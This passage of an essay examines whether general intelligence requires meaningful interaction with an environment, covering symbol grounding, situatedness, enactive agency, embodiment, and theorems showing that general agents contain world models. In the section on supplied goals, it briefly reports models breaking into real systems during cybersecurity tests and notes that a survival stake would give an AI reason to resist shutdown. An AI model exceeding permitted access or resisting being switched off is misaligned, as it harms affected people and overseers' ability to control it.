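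They also argue that having senses doesn't guarantee a connection of this kind. They imagine a device, the Sensorigraph, that records everything people sense and every movement they make over a lifetime, and a model trained on the recordings to predict what comes next. The model would connect the word "lemon" with a colour, a sour taste and the movement of squeezing, which no model trained only on text could do. But it would have only recordings of other people's encounters with lemons. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish *sensorimotor grounding*, a connection to sensation and movement, from *referential grounding*, a connection to the things themselves. The model in their example has as much sensorimotor grounding as possible, but that doesn't settle whether it has any referential grounding.

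Text carries some information about the structure of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and it then did well at producing codes for other colour words. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough for reference, because it is too easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. They think reference also needs the right causal history, and that some language models have one, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related proposal that if a model's words refer to anything, it is because people's use of words to refer has left patterns in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside the model.

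Suppose all this is wrong, and a language model's words refer to nothing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether such models could be just as successful anyway. This matters a lot here because the claim about general intelligence is about competence.

An assistant that reliably refunds the right customers must have internal states that track who is owed a refund. If grounding means only this, any agent that does its job well in a changing office already has enough of it. Kugele and Franklin's examples from human disorders fit this modest sense. Someone with agnosia, who can't recognise familiar objects, will have trouble cooking dinner. But if grounding means something more, which even an assistant that never made a mistake could lack, then lacking it doesn't affect competence, though it may affect whether the assistant understands what it is doing. Coelho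 Mollo and Millière leave that question open, but doubt that grounding alone is enough for understanding.

### Situated systems

According to Steunebrink and colleagues, a system is *situated* if it meets three requirements:

- It operates in the real world, which is complex and noisy and doesn't wait for it.
- It has a causal model of how its actions affect what its sensors report.
- It uses feedback from the environment to update this model.

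A system is called *endogenously* situated if its model also covers its own capabilities, such as its battery life or how much it can lift.

They credit this definition to Pei Wang, but Wang (2009), in *Embodiment*, doesn't require a causal model. He requires that a system handle uncertainty in real time and that its symbols get their meaning from its experience. He says that his reasoning program, NARS, lacks the knowledge and resources to build a model of the world and works from a summary of its past experience instead.

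A thermostat wired backwards shows why a causal model might be useful. It will keep making a cold room colder, whereas a system with a model of its own heater could detect that the temperature kept moving the wrong way and reverse its responses. Players of ARC-AGI-3 face a similar problem at the start of every game, when they have to learn what the keys do. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false model of what clicking did, and it lost because it never corrected that model.

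But in familiar conditions, an agent can do well without such a model. The bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food by changing how its flagella (the whip-like threads that propel it) rotate. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in a paper discussed below, the bacterium registers only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling. It has no information about where it is, or even that it is moving through space. Natural selection has already matched its responses to its surroundings, much as an engineer matches a thermostat's wiring to a heater. An agent needs situatedness when nothing has matched its responses to its conditions in advance, and a general intelligence, by definition, has to cope with some such conditions.

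### The enactive account of agency

The *enactive* tradition in philosophy and cognitive science traces the mind to the activity by which living things maintain themselves. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turns this idea into three conditions for being an agent, a much stricter definition than most AI researchers use.

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line.
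- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of what it does.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates what it does according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by that norm.

Gas in a container lacks individuality, because only the container holds it together. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the source of the activity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm of hers. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It produces and repairs its own membrane, drives its own movements, and will die if it doesn't find enough to eat.

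The second condition is surprisingly hard to state. It can't be about who supplies the energy, because the wind does most of the work for a gliding bird, and gliding is still something the bird does. Nor can it be about who has more influence at each moment, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are both at the mercy of gravity nearly all the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution, in slightly simplified notation, is

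dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The third applies only when the agent's own state changes p, a subset of the conditions in Q. By tensing her legs, the diver moves herself from solid ground into free fall, which the person who slips doesn't do. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is incomplete, because the modeler often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state.

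The most demanding condition on the list rests on normativity. A clock can be wrong only by the standards of people who want to know the time, whereas a living thing has its own standard because it is precarious, meaning it will fall apart unless it keeps doing certain things. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an interaction becomes "meaningful for the agent" when the agent compensates for a threatening departure from a norm it generates itself. They conclude that a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency, which would exclude every program that simply maximises a reward its engineers chose. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) has since extended the account from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

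A firefighter who runs into a burning building risks her survival, yet her interaction with the fire is as meaningful as any. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain such cases because they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that an agent may be maintaining its habits or the coherence of its behaviour instead of its body. Perhaps the firefighter is maintaining herself as someone who doesn't leave people to die. This makes the account more believable for humans but harder to use against machines, since a program might have self-sustaining habits too.

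It is also unclear what self-maintenance would add to competence. Suppose two robot cooks run the same software. One has to buy its electricity by selling soup, and will shut down for good if its customers leave. The other's owner pays the bill. If they cook the same way, their soup will be equally good. The need to survive may explain how animals became skilful, but a machine could acquire the same skill in another way.

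### Six cases

The robot in this table recognises and handles objects using cameras and arms. The other cases are as simple as they sound.

| | Influence | Response | Goal | Grounding | Situatedness | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely | No symbols to ground | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No symbols to ground | No | Yes |
| Go program in self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within the game | No | No |
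| Chatbot answering one question | No | No | Unclear | Disputed | No | No |
| Coding agent running tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Robot in a kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Harnad's account | If it learns how its own arms work | No |

The bacterium meets the most demanding condition but not the two before it, so meeting one condition doesn't imply meeting the earlier ones. Someone could accept that self-maintenance is what makes an interaction meaningful and still think that a bacterium understands nothing.

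A thermostat seems to follow a rule for when to turn on the heating, but Harnad points out that this rule isn't represented anywhere inside it. Kugele and Franklin likewise say that only a system with representations can be intentional. A bacterium's receptors arguably represent food, but this would be a much thinner kind of representation than a word.

The Go program's games count as interaction even though it plays against a copy of itself. It doesn't control the replies to its moves, and each reply changes what it should do next.

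The chatbot and the coding agent may contain the same language model. The chatbot writes its answer and stops, so it never observes the answer's effects. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, but those words come from the model. The coding agent changes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Whether a model interacts therefore depends on both the model and how people have set it up. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* similarly excludes basic chatbots, because it requires an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It also requires an agent to plan several steps ahead and to keep track of the state of its environment between interactions, which would exclude the thermostat.

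### Whether an agent needs a body

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes the *physical grounding hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action, so typed input and output don't count.

Brooks argued partly from how long evolution took. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. By his dates, humans in roughly their present form are only 2.5 million years old, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving around and sensing a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can do both.

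His other argument was his robots. One of them, Allen, would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away without hitting anything. Brooks then gave it an urge to wander and, on top of that, a tendency to head for distant places, while the original avoidance behaviour kept working underneath. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects but stopped short of them, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks reported that mobile robots built around symbols did worse. (He also concluded that such robots hardly need internal models, which is a separate claim.)

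The evolutionary argument is weak. By Brooks's dates, photosynthesis took about a billion years to appear after the first cells, but engineers made solar panels without reproducing it. Language models have acquired a great deal of language, expert knowledge and reasoning without moving through a physical environment. This fits Brooks's view that these abilities are easier than they look, but not his view that they depend on physical sensing and movement.

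*Functionalists* reply more generally that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If so, a keyboard can do the job of an eye and a screen the job of a hand, as long as the right things happen in between. Wang similarly argues that a laptop has a body, its hardware, and that the currents in its cables are as physical as the light entering a robot's camera. He thinks the important difference is that people give a program tidy questions and wait for its answers, while a robot climbing a staircase gets no such help. We could remove that advantage without building a robot, by exposing the program to contradictory information, impossible questions and deadlines.

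Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied to Brooks by proposing software robots, or *softbots*, that would work in real operating systems and databases. He argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. His group's softbot for the Unix operating system had to plan with incomplete information and switch between planning and acting. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described the Internet Softbot, which used email and file-transfer programs as its effectors and search tools as its sensors. Today's coding agents work in much the same way.

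Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend the opposite view. They argue that even abstract planning must account for physical limits. A robot can't plan a route through a building without considering the height of the doorways and how much weight the floor can bear. This is true, but a planner could get both figures from a drawing. They also think that most discerning researchers won't accept that a system has general intelligence until it has successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time. That is a prediction about what will persuade people, so it belongs with the evidential reading. Their definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, which brings their position much closer to Etzioni's.

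Some philosophers mean something stronger by embodiment. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* uses the term "deep embodiment" for the view that a body is essential to a mind, unlike a tool that the mind could put down. An interview in The Philosopher, *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction*, considers whether such views imply that only "real meat" will do. In an article from USC Chan, part of the University of Southern California, the researcher Kadambi argues that AI doesn't truly understand the world because it doesn't experience it, citing systems that mistook a set of dots for a constellation. That mistake is a failure of competence, and better training might correct it without giving the systems a body, but this would leave open whether they understood the dots.

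The claim about general intelligence therefore requires an agent to have a body only in the sense used in Ma's *Embodiment without Body*, which treats a body as an interaction boundary. The agent must be able to affect the world and be affected by it. An agent without arms can't wash dishes, so it can do fewer things than one with arms. A person paralysed from the neck down is limited in the same way, but we wouldn't say she lacks general intelligence.

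### Simulations and conversations

A flight simulator responds to the pilot's actions. If she pulls the nose up too far, the simulated plane stalls, and she has to recover. This meets the first three conditions, so a simulation is an environment, even though a simulated crash injures nobody. It is uncertain how well a particular simulation prepares an agent for anything else. Tan and Jaiswal note that the real world is unpredictable, never repeats itself exactly and doesn't pause while an agent thinks. A simulation can have some of these features, but only if its designers build them in.

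Conversation is a harder case, because Harnad's dictionary makes it seem that words lead only to more words. Wang replies that a dictionary stays the same whatever you do with it, while the other person in a conversation responds. Suppose a technician on the telephone is helping a customer whose internet connection has failed. She asks which lights are on, tells him to unplug a cable, hears that nothing has changed, and tries something else until the connection returns. She has repaired a router she has never seen, using only words. A system that communicates only by text can do the same. The chatbot in the table fails because it gives a single answer and receives no report of what happened. If it carried on the conversation, it could meet the first three conditions too.

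Verbal descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. The customer may call an orange light red, or not mention that he has plugged the cable into the wrong socket. Tan and Jaiswal make this point about descriptions such as "a person smiling", which suggests happiness when the person may not be happy. So conversation often provides less reliable cues than direct observation, and the calculation about flexible response showed how much reliability can matter. Conversation can also be too easy, since people tend to guess what a confused partner meant.

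### Goals that others supply

Steunebrink and colleagues want AI "as tool" rather than "as organism", so they expect its users to set its goals. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* accepts both goals that come from outside and goals a system generates itself. Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept goals merely imposed from outside.

Where a goal comes from doesn't seem to affect whether an agent can pursue it. Our hunger comes from natural selection, and a surgeon may be operating on a particular patient only because the hospital scheduled it. If the power fails, she will still finish the operation by torchlight. She shows the persistence and plasticity of goal-directed behaviour even though the hospital set the goal. The same is true of the assistant rebooking a traveller's journey to Lyon.

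Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the surgeon has made the goal her own. They accept that norms can come from society as long as the individual internalises them and success or failure has some effect on her. But this effect could be small. If the surgeon were retiring that evening and didn't care about her reputation, the operation would be just as skilful.

A weakness of supplied goals is that instructions don't cover every situation. They didn't cover the situations in which models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. To know when to stop, those models needed to give proper weight to other people's interests. A stake in its own survival wouldn't make an agent do this, just as it doesn't make a bacterium care about anyone else. It would also give an AI agent a reason to resist being switched off.

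### What the claim needs

If the claim is about competence, a meaningful interaction requires influence, response and a goal. The agent acts, observes what its actions did, and uses this to get closer to its goal. In unfamiliar settings, it also needs one part of situatedness, the ability to find out what its own actions do. Without it, the agent will be stuck as soon as its actions stop doing what it expects. It doesn't have to operate in the real world, since simulations count as environments. Any grounding beyond tracking the relevant facts is a matter of whether a system understands, rather than whether it is competent. Self-maintenance is relevant to what makes something alive, or makes things matter to it.

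This division is an interpretation, and it doesn't appear in quite this form in the work discussed above. It implies that a thermostat's interaction with a room is meaningful in the sense the claim requires. A general intelligence must then differ from a thermostat in how many goals and environments it can handle, and in whether it can cope with new ones.

Harnad or Kugele and Franklin might object that this gives machines credit for work that people do. A coding agent's tests pass or fail without anyone interpreting them, but a person decided what the program was for and whether those tests were the right ones. Without people, they might say, the agent would no longer seem competent. This is a good reason to test agents on tasks where nobody has prepared the success criteria. If an agent also did well on those tasks, the objection would have to be about understanding rather than competence.

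An enactivist would raise a more fundamental objection. To call an agent competent, we have to say where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as success. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an observer settles both for an artefact. A coding agent's competence would then be like a clock's accuracy, which is real but exists only in relation to what people want. Performance tests couldn't refute this objection, because it isn't a prediction about performance. Someone who accepts it can agree that the coding agent will fix the program and still deny that the agent is intelligent.

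Enactivists can also predict that a system with nothing at stake will fail to notice what matters in a situation that nobody has defined for it. If that turned out to be true, self-maintenance would be necessary for competence too, and the line drawn here would be in the wrong place. A related argument against machine intelligence concerns affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer an organism.

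## Why a general agent must know how its environment responds

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to find out what its actions do, but it is less obvious that it has to store what it finds. In a 1991 paper, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. If a robot needs to know where a chair is, it can look, and what it sees will be more up to date than any internal map. His robot Allen avoided people in roughly this way, by reacting to its current sensor readings.

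Brooks argues against an objective model of the world that identifies every object and tracks it over time, in passages quoted by *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrows his paper's title. Critics often took him to make the broader claim that a robot should have no internal representations at all, a criticism he mentions in another passage quoted there.

That sort of model describes how things are, which an agent can often find out by looking. Looking is less useful for finding out what an action would do. A robot can see a glass on the edge of a table, but if it pushes the table to find out whether the glass will fall, the glass may break. In what follows, a *world model* is information from which one can predict how the environment will respond to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "loosely defined",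 since researchers also use it for things like video generators. Zhu adds that a *policy*, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, can contain a world model implicitly. An agent may therefore have one even if no separate part of it makes predictions.

### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years before Brooks's paper, Conant and Ashby (1970) published a theorem that seemed to refute his view. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they wrote that model-making was now "compulsory" for anyone designing a regulator, and that a brain must also model its environment to be successful and efficient.

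They consider events in a system, a regulator's responses to them, and the outcomes that the two produce together. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. In the dial example that illustrated Ashby's law of requisite variety, the event is where a disturbance leaves the dial, the response is how far the agent turns it, and the outcome is where the dial ends up.

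If a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy, all its responses to position 4 must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome 1 and others to outcome 7, it could lower the entropy further by always choosing whichever of these outcomes is already more common overall. Since the responses all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this list of responses a model of the system.

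That is a very weak sense of "model". If the dial has a reset button, an agent that always presses it is a perfect regulator, and its list of responses is "press reset" nine times. Nobody could learn how the dial moves from this list, and the agent doesn't need to see the dial. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also object that a policy can satisfy the theorem by taking the same action in every state.

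Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. An agent that always leaves the dial at 5 has zero entropy, even if its owner wanted 1. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, although they call these "unnecessarily complex".

*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people still debate whether the original paper proves what its title claims. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem also relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still fully accepts the strong reading, that regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as having one. But it denies that the theorem helps show that machines are conscious.

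In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers every good regulator. They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, conditions stay acceptable forever. For each of the agent's internal states, an observer can list every state the environment could be in at the same time while regulation is working, and treat that list as what the agent believes in that state. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new observations.

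However, the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. That belief never changes with evidence, as a detective's beliefs do when she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Holding something steady therefore doesn't take much of a world model. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model can be this trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

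### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind get a stronger result by demanding more of the agent, which must be able to achieve many different goals, including ones that take many steps.

In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent chooses among at least two actions, and the environment then moves to a new state with a certain probability. For example, if a robot in front of a sticky door gets into the corridor seven times out of ten when it pushes the door, the *transition probability* P for that state, action and new state is 0.7. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, though it may need many attempts. A world model is a set of estimates, one for each transition probability, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

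The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. For example, "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

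Even the best possible agent will sometimes fail because the environment is partly random, so Richens and colleagues measure other agents against it. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to depth n, is at least 1 − δ times the best agent's chance. For example, if the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. If δ is 0, the agent does as well as the best possible one, and if δ is 1, any agent meets the bound. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

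### How a choice reveals a probability

If the maintenance robot is good at such tasks and goes straight to find an engineer, we can infer that the repair probably had a poor chance of success. The proof turns this kind of inference into a way of measuring transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot at the sticky door has to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times; or
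- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

After each push, it goes back to where it started. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so all it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and the first button it presses shows which one it picked. If P is 0.7, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
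|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red when k reaches 7. Someone who had never seen the door could try different values of k, notice the switch, and divide 7 by 10 to get 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and new state would produce a complete world model.

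An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, it is allowed to pick the worse alternative only when that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. This is true when k is 6 or 7, but not when it is 5 or 8. So the robot must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate of P will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

These goals may seem chosen to produce the result, because asking a robot to bet on a door is close to asking it for the probability. A robot could be excellent at repairing machines but bad at such bets, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. But the proof uses only a small number of goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also work.

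Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler set of choices. For example, the robot might choose between getting through the door three times in a row and failing on a single push. If P is 0.7, the chances are 34% and 30%, so a perfect robot chooses the three successes. The chance of four successes in a row is 24%, so it would choose the single failure over those. Together, these two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72. They are also closer to ordinary planning, in which an agent often has to decide whether to rely on something working several times in a row.

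The examiner in this procedure needs only the robot's first move and never has to watch it push the door. But the estimates are reliable only if the robot is competent. If it pressed buttons according to a false idea of the door, the examiner would get a false world model and couldn't tell without trying the door. So the procedure doesn't count against the evidential reading of the claim, on which a system must interact to show that it is generally intelligent.

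### The error bound

Each push accounts for two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting the right result) and the button accounts for one more. So m pushes make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. The average number of successes is mP, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is √(mP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues prove that the agent switches within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. Dividing by m, and then writing (n − 1)/2 for m, gives their bound on the error:

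|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P̂ is the estimate of P.

Take a P of 0.5 and a depth of 51, which means 25 pushes. The standard deviation is 2.5 successes. For a perfect agent, the error is therefore at most 2.5/25, or 0.10. If δ is 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.14. Here are the limits for some other agents when P is 0.5:

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
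| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. The last column shows, most surprisingly, that even this agent must have an accurate model of its environment if it can do that well on goals with thousands of sub-goals.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 51, the limit on the error is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. If a company's payment system issues 1% of refunds twice, an assistant could meet the theorem's standard without knowing this. The standard treats every failure alike, so an agent can meet it while ignorant of rare but disastrous events.

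### Agents that look one step ahead

The proof depends on goals with several sub-goals. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, even to act perfectly.

Suppose the robot's goal is to be in the corridor at the next step, and it can either push the door or pull it. It only has to know which is more likely to work. It would push whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing works 2% of the time and pulling 1%. If every action in an environment had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, and the agent's choices would be compatible with any transition probabilities. Offering alternatives doesn't help the examiner either, because a goal like "be in the corridor or the kitchen at the next step" only adds to the states that count as success.

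This explains how simple agents can do well. A thermostat's rule has to reflect that turning the heater on in a cold room is better than leaving it off, but not how fast the room will warm up. The success of Brooks's robots is also consistent with the theorem, but is only weak evidence that reacting from moment to moment would work for an agent with many long-term goals.

Brooks could point to the more recent success of *model-free* agents, whose designers don't give them a separate model to plan with. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that these agents now perform a wide range of tasks, but reply that there is growing evidence of implicit world models inside them. One would expect this if the theorem applies to these agents.

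### Recovering world models from agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each length. They then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

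Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and their choices revealed more. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Much deeper goals hardly helped, since the error for the best-trained agents was still 0.031 at depth 600. At that point, the error probably came mainly from gaps in the agents' knowledge rather than from how the researchers questioned them. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth that an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04.

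All the agents failed completely at some goals. The error bound therefore guaranteed nothing about them, because it requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal. The procedure still worked, which suggests that an agent needs to do well only on average. This makes it more plausible that the result applies to real systems, which all fail at some goals.

Richens and colleagues built the agents in this experiment to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, then hid the model from the recovery procedure. They showed that the model can be recovered from the agents' behaviour, at least in a small environment. Because the agents were built to learn a model, the experiment is not evidence that model-free agents develop one.

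### Random choices and hidden states

A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons picks the better one half the time. If it does everything else right, it succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, but the examiner learns nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below 0.5, which excludes the coin-tosser. An agent with δ below 0.5 has to favour the better button whenever the difference between the alternatives is large enough. The examiner looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose red than blue.

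An agent can't avoid needing a world model just by randomising, but the guarantee is weaker than before. For a P of 0.5, a depth of 51 and a δ of 0.25, the limit on the error is about 0.22, compared with 0.12 for an agent that never chooses at random.

Cifuentes also removed the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem then applies even to an agent that sees nothing, because the goals have no deadline. If a blind robot presses a button and then wanders at random, it will eventually have pushed the door ten times, and the door will have opened as often as it would for a robot that can see. The blind robot may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Its only decision is which button to press, and it needs to know P to make that decision well.

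Cifuentes finds this odd too, and considers stating goals in terms of what the agent can observe. The theorem then fails in the extreme case where all states look the same to the agent, because it can do as well as possible without knowing anything about them. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. An office assistant can see some of its environment and usually has deadlines, so it falls between the cases that these proofs cover. How much of a world model such an agent must have is an open question.

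### Adapting to a changed environment

General intelligence involves competence in many environments as well as at many goals. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have a causal model, which includes what causes what. Richens and colleagues explain in a later paper that an agent needs less than this to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same.

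An agent might control a greenhouse with a cooling button that always opens a vent and starts a fan within the same step. The vent may trigger the fan, or the fan may trigger the vent, but the transition probabilities are the same either way. If the greenhouse never changes, the agent can achieve any goal without knowing which triggers the other, because it can predict that pressing the button will produce both.

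Then someone jams the vent shut. The fan will still start if it triggers the vent, but not if the vent triggers it. An agent that must keep cooling the greenhouse after such changes needs to know which one triggers the other, though it may be able to find out by pressing the button again.

Steunebrink and colleagues' definition of a situated system also includes a causal model of how the system's actions affect its observations. The two theorems help explain why a general agent needs such a model, while a bacterium with few goals in familiar conditions does not.

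### Goals and environmental complexity

The theorem for many goals applies even to an environment with a handful of states, as long as the agent can achieve a wide enough range of long goals there. The need for a world model comes from the variety and length of the goals. A larger environment has more to know, but a thermostat needs very little information even in a complicated building.

Richens and colleagues suggest that this could change how we explain the evolution of planning and imagination. Other theories attribute such abilities to particular pressures, such as uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life. But a solitary animal that had to get simple either-or tasks right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would also need a world model that could support planning and imagination. These abilities may have evolved this way, but the theorem only establishes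 what an animal would need to succeed at such tasks. We would still have to find out whether natural selection ever favoured animals that succeeded at them.

### Limits of the theorem

Real environments violate several of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier state, as the robot in the proof can go back to the door and try again. But an assistant that deletes a company's only customer database may have no way to restore it.

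Real environments also change. Treating whatever changes as part of the state sometimes solves this problem. For example, a thirty-day refund period and a fourteen-day one could belong to different states, with a fixed probability of moving from one to the other. But describing a whole office this way would take an enormous number of states, most of which would never occur. If the probabilities themselves change in ways that no fixed list of states can capture, the theorem doesn't apply.

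Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent uses its world model. Suppose an agent only looked up its actions in a table that listed the right one for every goal and every possible history. An examiner could still work out the transition probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

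Such a table would be too large to build, though. The environment in the experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, which make 100 state-action pairs. Any set of these pairs can be the target of a sub-goal, so there are about 10^30 possible targets even before sub-goals are combined. A working agent has to produce its choices from something far more compact. A world model that it consults is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't exclude others.

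An accurate world model isn't enough to make an agent competent either. In principle, the agent could use it to work out how to pursue any well-defined goal without further practice. But working out what to do can be far harder than knowing what each action does. For example, someone who has only learned the rules of Go knows what each move does to the board but will still struggle to choose good moves.

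### Knowing and learning

Premise 3 of the four-step argument requires a competent agent to respond to the effects of its past actions. If Richens and colleagues are right, an agent with many long-term goals must also be able to predict, at least implicitly, what its actions would do. This would strengthen the case that general intelligence involves more than reacting well.

The agent need not have acquired this knowledge by interacting. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" a world model, but the proof uses only the agent's choices, not its past. If engineers gave a robot the correct transition probabilities and a good planning procedure, the robot could meet the theorem's conditions before it had taken any action. The agents in the experiment did learn, but from records of random actions, so they never chose actions to gain information.

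The theorem therefore leaves the developmental reading open. It might still be true that, in practice, nobody can write down or record enough about the real world for an agent to manage without acting. Richens and colleagues lean towards this view for environments too complicated to model in advance, concluding that an agent there will need to do some of its learning while doing its task, and can learn only as fast as the environment responds.

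## Whether that knowledge must be learned by acting

An agent learns *passively* if it learns from records of what happened, without having chosen any of the recorded actions. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment learned this way, but in an environment with only 20 states. Two well-known problems give reason to doubt that passive learning is enough in general. Records often leave it unclear what causes what, and an agent that copies an expert may not have learned what to do after a mistake the expert never made.

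### Seeing and doing

A shop's sales records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what customers would do if the shop doubled its prices, because they would be reacting to something new. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses examples like these in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) to separate questions about what we see from questions about what would happen if we did something. Questions about what would have happened if we had acted differently are harder still.

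The shop could answer the question about prices by raising them and watching what happens. This is an *intervention*, an action that sets some part of the environment to a chosen value so that someone can see its effects.

More records of the same kind may not make up for a missing intervention. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take a drug, and half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't. Perhaps the drug does nothing. But Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe another set of causes that fits. In this version, the patients belong to four groups of equal size:

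| Group | Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover if given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

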